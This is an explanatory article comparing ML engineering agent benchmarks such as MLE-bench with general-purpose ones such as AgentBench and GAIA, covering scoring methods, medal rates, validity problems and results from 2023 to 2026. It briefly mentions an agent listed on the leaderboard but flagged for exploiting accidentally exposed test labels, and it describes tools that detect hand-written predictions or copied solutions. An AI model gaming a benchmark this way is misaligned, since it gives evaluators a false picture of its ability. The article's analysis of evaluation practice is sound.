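# What machine-learning engineering benchmarks and general-purpose benchmarks measure in AI agents, and what each leaves out

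## What is an agent benchmark, and what are the two kinds?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code interpreter and reading each result before taking the next step. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of tasks and a scoring method that researchers can use to compare agents.

Agent benchmarks come in two main kinds. In an ML engineering benchmark, each task consists of building, training or improving a machine-learning model. In a general-purpose benchmark, the tasks cover many everyday or digital activities that a person could do without knowing any machine learning, such as finding a fact on the web, changing file permissions or shopping online. The tasks are so different that it is not obvious how much we can conclude about an agent's overall ability from a high score on one kind.

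### The parts of a benchmark, and one run through them

*GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023), a test for general AI assistants, includes a spreadsheet question that shows all the parts at a small scale. An Excel file lists a fast-food chain's sales by menu item, and the agent has to work out how much the chain took from food, excluding drinks. The task consists of an instruction, any files that come with it, and a condition for success. The environment is whatever the agent can look at and act on, which here is the file and a place to run code. The agent is GPT-4 inside a harness, the program around the model that gives it tools, memory and a loop of steps. This harness runs the Python code that GPT-4 writes and passes the output back to it.

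In a short run, GPT-4 writes code to load the file, then code to add up the columns for burgers, hot dogs, salads, fries and ice cream, skipping soda, and answers $89,706.00. A grader, here a small scoring function, compares the answer with a key, allowing for trivial differences of format, and marks it right. The same procedure is repeated over hundreds of questions, and the score is the percentage marked right. The last part is the human reference. People who answered the GAIA questions got 92% of them right, so unanswerable questions can't explain an agent's low score.

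In longer tasks, it matters whether the grader checks the transcript or the outcome. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by Anthropic's engineers, defines the transcript as the full record of a run and the outcome as the state of the environment when the run ends. An agent that books flights may end its transcript by saying that the flight is booked, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The guide also recommends several attempts at each task, because the same agent can pass on one attempt and fail on the next.

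A benchmark score measures a model and a harness together, and changing the harness can reverse a ranking. *MLExpert* (2026) reports results on a 22-task version of MLE-bench, a test made from competitions on Kaggle, a website where people compete to build the most accurate model for a given dataset. The main measure is the medal rate, the share of attempts that would have won at least a bronze medal. In the harness developed in that project, the model Nex-N2.5-mini had a medal rate of 47.0% and Ornith-1.5-35B-A3B had 39.4%. In Claude Code, a general coding harness, Ornith ranked higher, with 47.0% to Nex-N2.5-mini's 36.4%. With only 22 tasks, luck could account for some of these differences.

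The final score also doesn't show what caused it. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering*, by two Google engineers (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026), describes developers who adjust a harness and see a benchmark score move by a few percentage points, but have no idea why.

### Why agents need tests of their own

Testing a model that only answers questions is simple, because a grader only has to check its response to a prompt. *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents* (Mohammadi, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares this to examining an engine, and compares testing an agent to testing the whole car under various driving conditions.

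One reason is that mistakes carry forward. Suppose an agent gets each step right 98% of the time and never notices an error. It would finish a 50-step task only about 36% of the time (0.98^50 ≈ 0.36). Real agents sometimes catch their errors, so this estimate is too low for them, but a question-and-answer test doesn't measure that ability to recover.

The environment also makes agents hard to test. An agent changes files, databases and web pages as it works, so testers have to build an environment for it to act in and reset that environment between attempts. *AgentBench* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2023), which has eight environments, reports that the text games then used as tests offered a closed list of moves and that most agent benchmarks covered only one environment.

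An agent's work is also harder to grade than a multiple-choice answer. The agent may produce a program, an edited file or a changed database, and the benchmark's designers may not have foreseen every good solution. Anthropic's guide describes a flight-booking problem in which the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. Its solution was better for the customer than the expected one, but the grader marked it as a failure.

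### What the tasks of each kind demand

*Benchmarking Large Language Models as AI Research Agents*, an early version of MLAgentBench, defines the ML engineering task this way: "given a task description and a dataset, build a high-performing model." Kaggle competitions fit this definition well because they all have the same form. *Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (2026) breaks that form down into a task description, datasets, an evaluation metric, a compute environment and a submission format. Its example is a competition to predict whether a Reddit comment violates a given rule, including rules that do not appear in the training data.

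A modern language model could read each comment and give its opinion, and in a general-purpose benchmark that would be a good solution. The rules of *MLE-bench* forbid this, because they require a model separate from the agent to produce the predictions (Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024). So the agent has to prepare the data, choose a method, write and run training code, check the result on data held back for that purpose, and decide what to change, repeating this until its time runs out. This is an end-to-end task, meaning that the agent takes it from the raw inputs to the final product without human help. It also has a difficulty that the spreadsheet question lacks, because training involves chance and, as *DeltaML-Bench* (2026) points out, the same code can get a different result the second time.

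General-purpose tasks are mostly shorter and far more varied. In AgentBench, an agent may have to make files read-only on a Linux machine, query a database, play a card game or put a pan on a dining table in a simulated house. In GAIA, the agent chooses its own tools to answer questions that may require web browsing, reading documents, or understanding images and sound. Each task is fairly shallow, and the difficulty comes from moving between unfamiliar settings, picking a suitable tool and following the instruction exactly.

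### Where the line blurs

Some well-known benchmarks fit neither definition neatly. SWE-bench (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) gives the agent the code of a real Python project and a description of a bug or a missing feature. The agent has to produce a patch, a set of edits to the code, and the grader runs the project's own tests on the result. This is expert work, and much of it (reading code, running it, working out why it fails) is also part of ML engineering, but the agent doesn't have to train a model. SWE-bench isn't general-purpose either, because it tests only one activity. It is best treated as a specialist test of software engineering that overlaps considerably with both kinds.

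In Terminal-Bench, an agent does tasks by typing commands into a computer's terminal. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), the benchmark's 89 tasks cover system administration, security, software engineering, scientific computing, data science and machine learning. As a whole, it is a general-purpose benchmark, though some of its tasks would belong in an ML engineering benchmark.

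Data-analysis tests are the hardest to assign to either kind. *Measuring Data Science Automation* (Testini, Hernández-Orallo and Pacchiardi, 2025) uses a list of sixteen activities that make up data science, from understanding a client's problem to releasing the data, and building models is one of them. Most of the tests it surveys cover a few of these activities and none covers all, so one data-analysis test may involve only sums and charts while another is close to a Kaggle competition. GAIA's fast-food question is itself a small data-analysis task, and GPT-4 solved it with pandas, a Python library for handling tables that ML engineers use every day.

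The difference is therefore one of degree, and depends on how much of the work consists of getting a model to learn from data. *Evolutionary Perspectives on the Evaluation of LLM-Based AI Agents* (Zhu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) instead groups benchmarks by environment, which puts a test built on machine-learning code among the coding benchmarks. That grouping is useful for someone setting up the software, but the demands of the task are a better guide to what a score implies about an agent's abilities.

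### Three reasons a score can mislead

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is meant to measure. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) set two conditions for agent benchmarks: an agent should be able to succeed at the task if and only if it has the ability, and the grader should pass the result if and only if the task succeeded. In the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service test in which some requests are deliberately impossible, an agent that returned nothing passed 38% of the time and beat an agent built on GPT-4o. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that only 53.4% of the papers offered any evidence of construct validity.

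Contamination is the presence of a test's tasks or solutions in a model's training data or search results. For example, Chan and colleagues found that when they gave the base model of GPT-4 the first few rows of the dataset from Kaggle's Titanic competition, it could reproduce several more from memory. An agent that has memorized such material may look skilled at a problem only because it has seen the problem before.

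A benchmark is saturated when its scores no longer separate the best agents. This happened to HumanEval, a set of short programming problems on which the top systems now get nearly identical scores. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a saturation index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best scores divided by the standard error of that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is small relative to its standard error and falls toward 0 as the gap grows. By this measure, nearly half of the 60 language-model benchmarks in the study were saturated.

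A high index alone doesn't show that a benchmark is saturated, though. Top models can also cluster at a low score, which Akhtar and colleagues call stagnation because the scores may spread out again with a new generation of models. Reaching the human reference isn't saturation either, since two agents can both beat people and still score differently.

### From 2023 to 2026

The founding tests of both kinds came out in 2023: AgentBench in August, MLAgentBench and SWE-bench in October, and GAIA in November. *MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2024, conference version) has 13 tasks, most of which start from working code that the agent has to improve. MLE-bench followed in October 2024 with 75 Kaggle competitions and no starting code. In August 2026, *ScienceFlow* (2026) still described MLE-bench as the de facto test for ML engineering agents.

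Newer machine-learning benchmarks have moved from engineering towards research. *MLR-Bench* (2025) covers open-ended research, and RE-Bench, also presented at a 2025 conference, compares agents with human experts on AI research and development. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) cites 2026 benchmarks including PostTrainBench, which covers the further training of language models, and AutoLab, which covers long research and engineering tasks. DeltaML-Bench, from August 2026, uses the code repositories of real research projects. In October, *Automating ML for Science* (2026) introduced AGENT4SCI, in which agents try to improve on published scientific models. It has a held-out test set and a separate evaluator, but no human reference yet.

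General-purpose benchmarks now also test agents in the terminal. *TerminalWorld* (2026), a benchmark from May, describes the shift from older tests, in which a model translated a sentence into a single shell command, to end-to-end tasks like those in Terminal-Bench. By August there was enough work on terminal agents for Bin, Yuan and colleagues (2026) to survey it in *Terminal Agents*.

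## What does MLE-bench measure, and how does it score an agent?

MLE-bench measures how often an agent can build a machine-learning model that would have won a medal in a past Kaggle competition. A competition's host chooses the scoring formula, and human teams often have weeks or months to improve their predictions. Chan and colleagues at OpenAI turned 75 finished competitions into tasks that an agent can attempt offline in a day, and kept the human leaderboards for comparison.

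### From 5,673 competitions to 75

Chan and colleagues started with the 5,673 finished competitions in Meta Kaggle, a public dataset about Kaggle. They dropped the Community Competitions, which are vetted less rigorously, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. At least two ML engineers from leading AI companies reviewed each competition in the final set.

Winning a medal in a competition had to take skills that matter in modern ML, and the competition's description had to be complete enough that nobody would need to search the discussion forum for details. The designers also had to be able to compute the metric on their own machines from predictions in a CSV file (a table stored as plain text). They avoided datasets that are common outside Kaggle, such as the handwritten digits of MNIST.

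As a result, every task has a clear goal and a number to optimize, which makes it easy to grade but better defined than most real projects. The tasks are varied and include spotting cacti in aerial photographs, predicting taxi fares in New York, predicting the magnetic interaction between two atoms in a molecule, and finding ink in scans of ancient scrolls. The original competitions offered a total of $1,948,016 in prizes. Developers can practice on seven further competitions, so they don't tune their agents to the 75 test tasks.

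Each task also has a complexity level, based on an estimate of how long an experienced ML engineer would need today to produce a sensible solution, excluding model training time. The 22 low-complexity tasks would take under 2 hours, the 38 medium ones 2 to 10 hours, and the 15 high ones more than 10 hours. A sensible solution may still be far from winning a medal. The competition to detect toxic comments counts as low complexity, but it had 4,539 teams according to *Diversity over Scale* (2026), so an agent has to place in roughly the top 450 to get even a bronze.

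The 22 low-complexity tasks also form a smaller version of the benchmark, MLE-bench Lite. Its datasets take up 158 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for the full set.

### Test sets, grading and rules

Kaggle often keeps a competition's test set private even after the competition ends. In those cases, Chan and colleagues made a new test set from the public training data, usually by holding back 10% of it. They then checked that the host's example submission got a similar score on the original and new test sets.

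Some competitions needed a different split. The taxi-fare competition has about 55 million training examples, so its new test set has 9,914 examples, like the original, instead of 10% of the data. For a competition about predicting what H&M customers will buy next, the test set is the last seven days of purchases. A few hosts had released their test labels, so MLE-bench could use the original test sets for those competitions.

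When MLE-bench rebuilds a test set, agents and humans are scored on different data. This probably matters little when there are thousands of examples, but some of the new test sets are tiny. The kidney-imaging test set has three of the original eight training samples, and the ancient-scrolls test set has one of the original three. In these competitions, one unusual image could decide whether an agent gets a medal. The designers expect the scores to be comparable to human scores "especially on average", which is reasonable across all the competitions but less so for any single one.

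The benchmark's code grades an attempt by scoring the agent's CSV file with the competition's own metric and finding where that score would have placed on the leaderboard. Kaggle has a public leaderboard, which teams can see while they compete, and a private one, which decides the final ranking on separate data. Chan and colleagues use the private one because they found that some Kaggle entries were overfitted to the public one.

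Human competitors can often submit up to five times a day and see a public score each time. Agents instead have a validation server, which they can use without limit, but it only reports whether the submission file has the right format, with an error message if it doesn't. To compare two models, an agent has to hold back some of its own training data and test both on it. If it does this badly, it may discard its best model.

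The rules require a trained model to make the predictions and forbid agents from looking at other people's solutions online. Two tools help enforce these rules. One uses a language model to search the agent's logs and code for hand-written predictions, calls to an outside language model, and attempts to reach unauthorized material. It flagged 14.1% of the medal-winning submissions by OpenAI's o1-preview as hand-written, but human reviewers cleared all of them. The other tool compares the agent's code with 50 leading public solutions to the same competition. Similarity above 60% leads to disqualification and a review, but no medal-winning submission in the original experiments reached that level.

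In the standard set-up, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 virtual processors, 440 GB of memory and one mid-range GPU, a 24 GB Nvidia A10. MLE-bench recommends running every competition at least three times so that the average depends less on luck. A single pass through all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU hours. o1-preview also used an average of 127.5 million input tokens and 15 million output tokens per pass.

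This set-up is the default, but developers may use other hardware or time limits as long as they report them. Many developers make such changes, which makes the scores harder to compare.

### How an agent wins a medal

Kaggle gives medals by rank, and the cut-offs depend on how many teams took part. Chan and colleagues apply the same rules to all 75 competitions, including some that didn't award medals on Kaggle.

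| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 100 | Best 40% | Best 20% | Best 10% |
| 100 to 249 | Best 40% | Best 20% | First 10 teams |
| 250 to 999 | First 100 teams | First 50 teams | First 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | Best 10% | Best 5% | First 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 1,500 teams, bronze goes to the top 10% (150 teams), silver to the top 5% (75 teams), and gold to the top 13 (10 plus 0.2% of 1,500). An agent whose score would have placed 120th gets a bronze, while one that would have placed 160th gets no medal.

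The gold cut-offs in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) follow this rule. They are rank 12 in a competition with 1,152 teams, rank 13 with 1,688 and rank 16 with 3,330. To win gold, the agent has to reach the score that corresponds to the cut-off rank. In the competition with 3,330 teams, which was about recognizing icebergs, that score is a log loss (an error measure, so lower is better) of 0.11374 or less.

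The medal rate counts every attempt separately. Three runs of each of the 75 competitions make 225 attempts, so 45 medals would give a medal rate of 20%. Chan and colleagues meant the measure to be demanding. They found only nine people who had won medals in more than 75 different Kaggle competitions.

### What the medal rate rewards and hides

The medal rate measures how often an agent reaches a high threshold across many different problems. It ignores how far above or below the threshold the agent finishes, and in a crowded competition the difference can be minute. In the cactus competition, the metric is AUC, a measure of how well a model separates two classes, where 1.0 is perfect. There were 1,221 teams, so a bronze should go to the top 122, but 150 teams tied at 1.0, so any medal requires a perfect score. According to *MLE-World* (2026), a submission with an AUC of 0.99996 ranks at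 the 87.7th percentile and wins no medal. Chan and colleagues list three other tasks in the benchmark's repository where the top and median scores are almost the same.

Other medals are now easy to get. One task is to detect insults in online comments, and only 50 teams competed in it. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* gives its gold threshold as an AUC of 0.83321. In *Diversity over Scale*, a small open model, Gemma 12B, wrote the starting program for this task without any feedback, and that program already scored 0.8806. Agents can use methods and pretrained models that the original competitors didn't have, so beating an old leaderboard doesn't show that an agent is a better engineer than the people on it.

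The medal rate also treats bronze and gold alike. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that won medals in 76.0% of competitions, compared with 62.7% for an earlier agent, MARS+. But MARS+ won gold in 33.8% of competitions and Pro² Agent in only 25.3%, so MARS+ looks better if the goal is to get close to the best human result rather than to do fairly well on most problems.

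Medal rates also don't reflect improvement below the bronze cut-off. In nine of the 17 competitions used in *MLE-World*, no submission won a medal. The agent Base AIDE had twice the gold rate of another agent, Fusion (11.8% against 5.9%), but Fusion produced valid submissions more often (96.1% against 78.4%), and its mean percentile on the human leaderboards was 10.4 points higher. *MLE-World* therefore bases its conclusions on the mean percentile and reports medal rates only for comparison with other work.

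Many papers therefore report several figures. *MLEvolve* (2026) reports, among other figures, the share of tasks with a valid submission, the share on which the agent beats half of the human competitors, and the "beat ratio", the average percentage of human competitors that the agent beats. An agent that beat 85% of the teams in every large competition would have a beat ratio of 85% and a medal rate of 0%.

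### Several attempts at the same task

To measure how much extra attempts help, Chan and colleagues use a statistic called pass@k. Suppose an agent makes n runs of a competition and c of them win a medal. Then pass@k is the probability that at least one of k runs, picked at random from the n, is a winner, averaged over all the competitions:

pass@k = average over competitions of [1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)]

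Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the share of possible picks that contain only failures.

For example, suppose 4 of 16 runs win a medal and k is 2. There are C(16, 2) = 120 possible pairs of runs, and C(12, 2) = 66 of them contain only failed runs. So pass@2 is 1 − 66/120 = 0.45, while pass@1 is 4/16 = 0.25.

In the original experiments, o1-preview's medal rate doubled from 16.9% with one attempt to 34.1% with eight. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, reached 17.0% with six attempts, about the same as o1-preview with one.

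These gains are large, but much smaller than they would be if every competition were equally hard. If o1-preview had a 16.9% chance of a medal on each independent attempt at every competition, it would win at least one medal in about 77% of them over eight attempts (1 − 0.831^8 ≈ 0.77). The actual figure was less than half of that, so its medals must have been concentrated in certain competitions, while in others it won none in eight attempts.

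Pass@8 can also overstate how well an agent would do in real use. It counts a success if any of the eight attempts won a medal, but a real user or agent would have to choose which attempt to submit without seeing the test labels.

### The first results, in 2024

The main experiment compared four models in AIDE, a harness built for Kaggle-style problems that keeps a tree of candidate solutions and repeatedly debugs or improves them. Chan and colleagues also tried GPT-4o in two general-purpose harnesses, where it did worse than in AIDE.

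| Model, in AIDE | Valid submission | Above human median | Any medal |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 82.8% | 29.4% | 16.9% |
| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 14.4% | 8.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 51.1% | 12.9% | 7.6% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 27.3% | 6.7% | 3.0% |

A good part of the difference between models came from how often they met the most basic requirement, producing a valid file. About 20% of o1-preview's valid submissions won a medal, compared with about 16% of GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o had produced valid files as often as o1-preview and still won medals with 16% of them, its medal rate would have been about 13%, closing roughly half the gap.

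o1-preview won medals on 34.3% of attempts at low-complexity tasks, 8.8% at medium and 10.0% at high. For tasks that take more than a couple of hours, the complexity level is evidently a poor guide to how hard a medal is to win. All the models struggled with competitions from after 2022.

GPT-4o's medal rate rose from 8.7% to 11.8% when it had 100 hours per competition instead of 24 and a limit of 5,000 candidate solutions instead of 500. It won many of its medals in the first couple of hours. When Chan and colleagues graded its best solution every hour, the number of medals sometimes fell because AIDE had replaced a medal-winning solution with one it wrongly judged to be better.

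The number of GPUs made almost no difference to GPT-4o's medal rate, which was 9.1% with no GPU, 8.7% with one A10 and 10.2% with two. These differences are within the margin of error. In the logs the researchers read from the two-GPU runs, the agent never tried to use the second GPU. So the result mostly reflects how GPT-4o worked, and an agent that plans its work to suit its hardware could benefit much more from a better machine.

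The transcripts showed some other common failures:

- Agents submitted invalid files even though they could have checked them on the validation server. Their instructions encouraged them to use it, but they didn't always do so.
- In the two general-purpose harnesses, agents often stopped early, sometimes within minutes, despite instructions to keep improving their score for the full 24 hours.
- One of these harnesses often let the agent open files thousands of lines long, which filled up the model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once).
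- Agents ran commands that overloaded the machine's memory or disk, which killed the process and ended the run.
- They rarely mentioned how long their code would take to run.

The last two are failures to plan around time and memory limits, and a test with short tasks probably wouldn't reveal them. More generally, the agents did well on competitions where a familiar method works, but had trouble finding bugs and recovering from their own mistakes.

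### Scores on the full set in 2026

On the official leaderboard in Chan and colleagues' repository, the best result on all 75 competitions rose from about 17% in October 2024 to 36% in September 2025 and 60% in late December 2025. By mid-February 2026, MLEvolve and another agent, PiEvolve, had both reached 61.3% with Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview model. Disarray was listed higher, at 77.8%, but flagged for known leakage. The flag marks agents whose developers say the agents exploit test labels that some tasks accidentally expose.

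Newer models account for much of the rise, though better harnesses contributed too. R&D-Agent, for instance, got 22.4% out of o1-preview in 2025.

The leaderboard has since fallen behind. A developer who tried to add a result in May 2026, warlockee (2026), in *Add Orze MLE-bench Lite results (90.91%, #1 on Lite)*, wrote that submissions had been on hold since a notice of April 24. More recent scores have to come from papers. Chen and colleagues collected published results on the full set in November 2026, leaving out agents that used feedback from the test set. These are some of the highest:

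| Agent | Model | Hardware | Time per task | Medal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | One A100 | 48 hours | 76.0% |
| Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | One A100 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| AIBuildAI-2 | Claude Opus 4.7 | One A100 | 24 hours | 70.7% |
| ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | Up to two GPUs | 24 hours | 70.2% |
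| MLEvolve | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | One H200 | 12 hours | 65.3% |
| MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | Two H100s | 24 hours | 62.7% |

The best agents now win medals in at least 70% of the competitions within the standard 24 hours, four times the best rate of 2024. Gemini 3.5 Flash is a lightweight model, so a stronger model in the same harness might do better.

The order of the agents near the top is much less certain. Pro² Agent had only one run at each time limit, winning 57 medals in one and 53 in the other. The scores of AIBuildAI-2, ScienceFlow and the 24-hour version of Pro² Agent are within half a percentage point of one another, which is less than one competition contributes to the score.

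The machines also differ. The A100, H100 and H200 are all much more powerful than the A10 in the standard set-up. MARS+ scored 62.7% on two H100s, while its predecessor, MARS, scored 56.0% on a single A100 with the same model and the same 24 hours. Some of that gain may come from hardware, but the comparison doesn't isolate the hardware's effect.

The effect of time is clearer. On the official leaderboard, PiEvolve with Gemini 3 Pro Preview has a medal rate of 52.0% after 12 hours and 61.3% after 24. It gained 9 points from 12 extra hours, whereas GPT-4o gained 3 points from 76 extra hours in 2024. Newer agents seem to make much better use of a long run. Similarly, *ScienceFlow* reports that its agent had won a medal in 35 of the 75 competitions after four hours and in 54 by the end.

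Those 54 competitions come to 72.0%, a figure that counts every competition in which at least one run won a medal. The 70.2% in the table is lower because it is the average medal rate of three separate runs, which is the standard measure.

To handle these differences, Chen and colleagues present their collected results as context and test their method in a separate experiment with matched models and budgets. *Praxist* (2026) evaluates every agent on the same pool of hardware and deliberately keeps its results separate from the public leaderboard. *Humanize MLE Agents* (2026) returns to a single A10 but allows only six hours, so its scores would not be directly comparable with those in the table either.

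### Scores on the Lite set

Many papers report only MLE-bench Lite, the 22 low-complexity tasks, where scores are considerably higher. In February 2026, MLEvolve scored 61.3% on the full set, with 80.3% on the low-complexity tasks, 57.9% on the medium ones and 42.2% on the high ones. Comparing its Lite score with another agent's full-set score would overrate MLEvolve by 19 points.

The Lite scores quoted earlier from *MLExpert* come from runs of up to 12 hours on one H200 GPU, which is half the standard time but on a much more powerful machine. Chen and colleagues looked at the quality of an agent's first complete solution, before the agent has used any score to improve it. Pro² Agent's first solutions won medals on 57.6% of the Lite tasks, averaged over three runs. In 2024, o1-preview won medals on 34.3% of attempts at the same tasks after up to 24 hours.

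The highest Lite scores need more careful reading. warlockee reports 90.91% for an agent called Orze, or 20 medals out of 22, from one 24-hour run on an H100. That count replaces the taxi-fare competition, where Orze got no medal because of what warlockee describes as a fault in the grader, with Spaceship Titanic, where Orze won gold but which isn't on the official Lite list. On the official 22 tasks, Orze would have 19 medals, or 86.4%. The Lite result in *Evolutionary Ensemble Search* (2026) counts the best medal recorded for each task over a whole development campaign. The developers could see the grades between versions and used them to decide what to change, so the paper warns against reading the figure as the agent's score on a single attempt.

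## What do AgentBench and GAIA measure?

AgentBench measures whether a model can operate eight small software environments, each with its own commands and rules, after reading a short description of them. GAIA measures whether an agent can find and combine information, usually from the open web, to reach a short factual answer. GAIA's successor, Gaia2, measures whether an agent can act on a user's behalf on a simulated phone where time passes and messages arrive.

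### The eight environments of AgentBench

Three of the environments involve code and data. In the operating-system environment, the model types commands into a real Linux terminal and by default has eight turns to answer a question about the machine or change something on it. Scripts then check the answer or the state of the machine. In the database environment, the model writes queries in SQL, the standard database language. If the task is to change a table, the grader compares a fingerprint of the whole table with that of a correctly changed one. The knowledge-graph environment uses Freebase, a collection of some 3 billion linked facts. That is too much for a model to read, so the model has at most 15 actions to find the answer using seven simple tools, such as one that lists all the relations of an entity.

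Three more are games. In the card game, the model plays against a simple program, and each side has a team of four fish with different powers. In the lateral-thinking puzzles, the model reads a strange story and asks yes-or-no questions to work out what really happened. GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, answers the questions. The household environment simulates rooms and objects in text.

The last two environments are web-based. In one, the model shops in an imitation online store with about a million products copied from Amazon. In the other, it chooses the next click or text entry on saved pages from real websites.

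Liu and colleagues scored 27 models in 2023. These are the scoring methods, with the average score of all the models and the score of GPT-4, the best one overall:

| Environment | What the score counts | Average | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Tasks solved | 10.8 | 42.4 |
| Database | Tasks solved | 13.0 | 32.0 |
| Knowledge graph | Overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones | 13.9 | 58.8 |
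| Card game | Games won (70%) and damage dealt (30%) | 12.0 | 74.5 |
| Lateral-thinking puzzles | Share of the hidden plot points guessed | 3.5 | 16.6 |
| Household | Tasks solved | 13.0 | 78.0 |
| Web shopping | Match between the purchase and the request | 30.7 | 61.1 |
| Web browsing | Single steps chosen correctly | 11.6 | 29.0 |

A score of 60 therefore means something different in each row. In the shopping environment, the score is the share of the customer's requirements that the product meets, counting each requested feature, each option and the price limit as one requirement. If a customer wants two features, one size and a maximum price, a product of the right type that lacks one feature but meets the other three requirements scores 0.75. In the browsing environment, Liu and colleagues score single steps because even the best models completed fewer than 10% of whole tasks.

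### One household task, turn by turn

For example, in one run GPT-4 is in a simulated bathroom with four cabinets, two sinks, a toilet and a countertop, and has to put a clean bar of soap on the countertop. Each turn, it may write a thought and must then give one action. The simulator replies with a sentence or two.

GPT-4 plans to find the soap, clean it and put it in place. It checks whether it is already carrying any soap, and it isn't. Then it opens each cabinet and finds a cloth, toilet paper, a bottle of soap, a candle and a spray bottle, but no bar of soap. It looks at both sinks and the toilet and doesn't find one there either. On its 13th turn, it gives up and reports that the task has failed.

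This isn't a valid action, so the simulator returns a message that nothing happens. GPT-4 concludes that it must have missed something, checks the toilet again, and then goes to the countertop, where the soap has been all along. It picks up the soap, cleans it at a sink, brings it back and puts it down. The run takes 20 actions and counts as a success.

Liu and colleagues see this as evidence that GPT-4 can question its own assumptions. It had probably assumed that the soap couldn't already be where it was supposed to end up. But GPT-4 would have failed if the simulator had accepted its report of failure as a final answer instead of letting it continue.

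In the same bathroom, GPT-3.5-turbo went wrong much earlier. It closed the first cabinet after searching it, then tried to examine the second one without walking over to it. The simulator returned a message that cabinet 1 was closed, and the model decided to examine cabinet 1 again.

### Eight scores combined into one

A plain average of the eight scores would give too much influence to environments where all the models do well, such as web shopping. Liu and colleagues therefore divide each score by the average score of the 27 models in that environment, and then average the eight results:

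overall score = (1/8) × sum over environments of (model's score / average score of the 27 models)

A model that was average on every task would score 1. GPT-4's operating-system result is 42.4/10.8 = 3.93, its household result is 78.0/13.0 = 6.00, and its shopping result is 61.1/30.7 = 1.99. Its average across all eight tasks is 4.01, so GPT-4 did about four times as well as the typical model of 2023. A perfect model would score about 10.1.

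Under this method, because the average puzzle score was only 3.5, one more percentage point on the puzzles adds almost nine times as much to the overall score as one more point in web shopping. The puzzles contribute about a third of the maximum score, although there are only 50 of them and a language model hosts the game. The weights stay fixed so that later models can be compared with earlier ones, and they therefore still reflect what was hard for the models of 2023.

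### How Liu and colleagues sort failed runs

Liu and colleagues record how each run ended. They call a run complete if it ended normally, whether or not the result was right. The other runs ended for one of four reasons:

- The model broke the required output format.
- It used the right format but chose an action that wasn't available.
- It ran out of turns or kept repeating itself.
- The conversation became too long for the model, which happened only with two older OpenAI models.

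The main cause varied by environment. Running out of turns ended 82.5% of the puzzle runs and 67.9% of the knowledge-graph runs. Choosing an unavailable action ended 64.1% of the household runs, and format errors ended 53.3% of the database runs.

The database figure is a problem for construct validity because a low score may mostly reflect careless formatting, and so doesn't show that a model doesn't know SQL. The rules in the database tasks are strict and a model gets no second try, whereas in the card game it gets five chances to give a legal move. In one database task, GPT-4 had to change a sports team's recorded capacity to 45,000. It correctly explained which SQL statement to use and showed the general pattern, but never wrote the actual command in the required form. The grader rightly counts this as a failure, since nothing in the database changed.

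The categories also describe how a run ended, which isn't always why it failed. An agent that runs out of turns may have planned badly, misread an early reply or lost track of what it had already tried. The harness may also contribute, because it drops older messages once the conversation exceeds about 3,500 tokens.

### AgentBench's results in 2023 and its use today

GPT-4 had the best score in six of the eight environments. Its overall score was 4.01, compared with 2.49 for Claude 2 and 2.32 for GPT-3.5-turbo. The best open model, CodeLlama-34B, scored 0.96. The commercial models averaged 2.15, and the open models, none larger than 70 billion parameters, averaged 0.51. The 2024 conference version of the paper added Claude 3 Opus, which scored 3.11 with the same environment weights, still below GPT-4.

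These results are old, but AgentBench is still used in a newer version called AgentBench FC. FC stands for function calling, which means the model calls tools through a structured interface instead of writing its actions as text in a prescribed format. This probably prevents many of the format errors seen in 2023. In June 2026, the top entry on its leaderboard scored 70.4%. That entry is Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, trained with a method called AgentRL.

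AgentBench FC is now used to train models as well as test them. The training method AgentRL has a model practice tasks in the benchmark's environments and rewards its successes. According to the method's abstract, as posted on the site Wizwand, open models trained this way on five agent tasks did significantly better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. The 70.4% therefore shows how well a model can master these particular environments with practice, while GPT-4's 2023 score was closer to a measure of how well a model copes with an unfamiliar one. The two figures are also on different scales.

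### The idea behind GAIA

By 2023, GPT-4 was doing very well on tests that most people find hard. It scored 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, on which people without specialist knowledge score 34.5%. Mialon and colleagues at Meta, Hugging Face and AutoGPT instead built GAIA from questions that people find easy but perhaps tedious. They think a general AI would need to be as robust as an average person on such questions.

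The GAIA paper compares its questions to "proof of work", where a computer must do a long calculation whose result is quick to check. A GAIA question may need a dozen correct steps, but the answer is a number or a few words.

Paid annotators wrote most of GAIA's questions, using sources that were likely to last, such as Wikipedia. Each answer had to be unambiguous and stay the same over time, and it couldn't already be on the internet in plain text. Two other annotators then answered each question independently. Of 623 draft questions, 68% passed as written, and Mialon and colleagues repaired or dropped the others. They estimate that each question took two hours of annotators' time.

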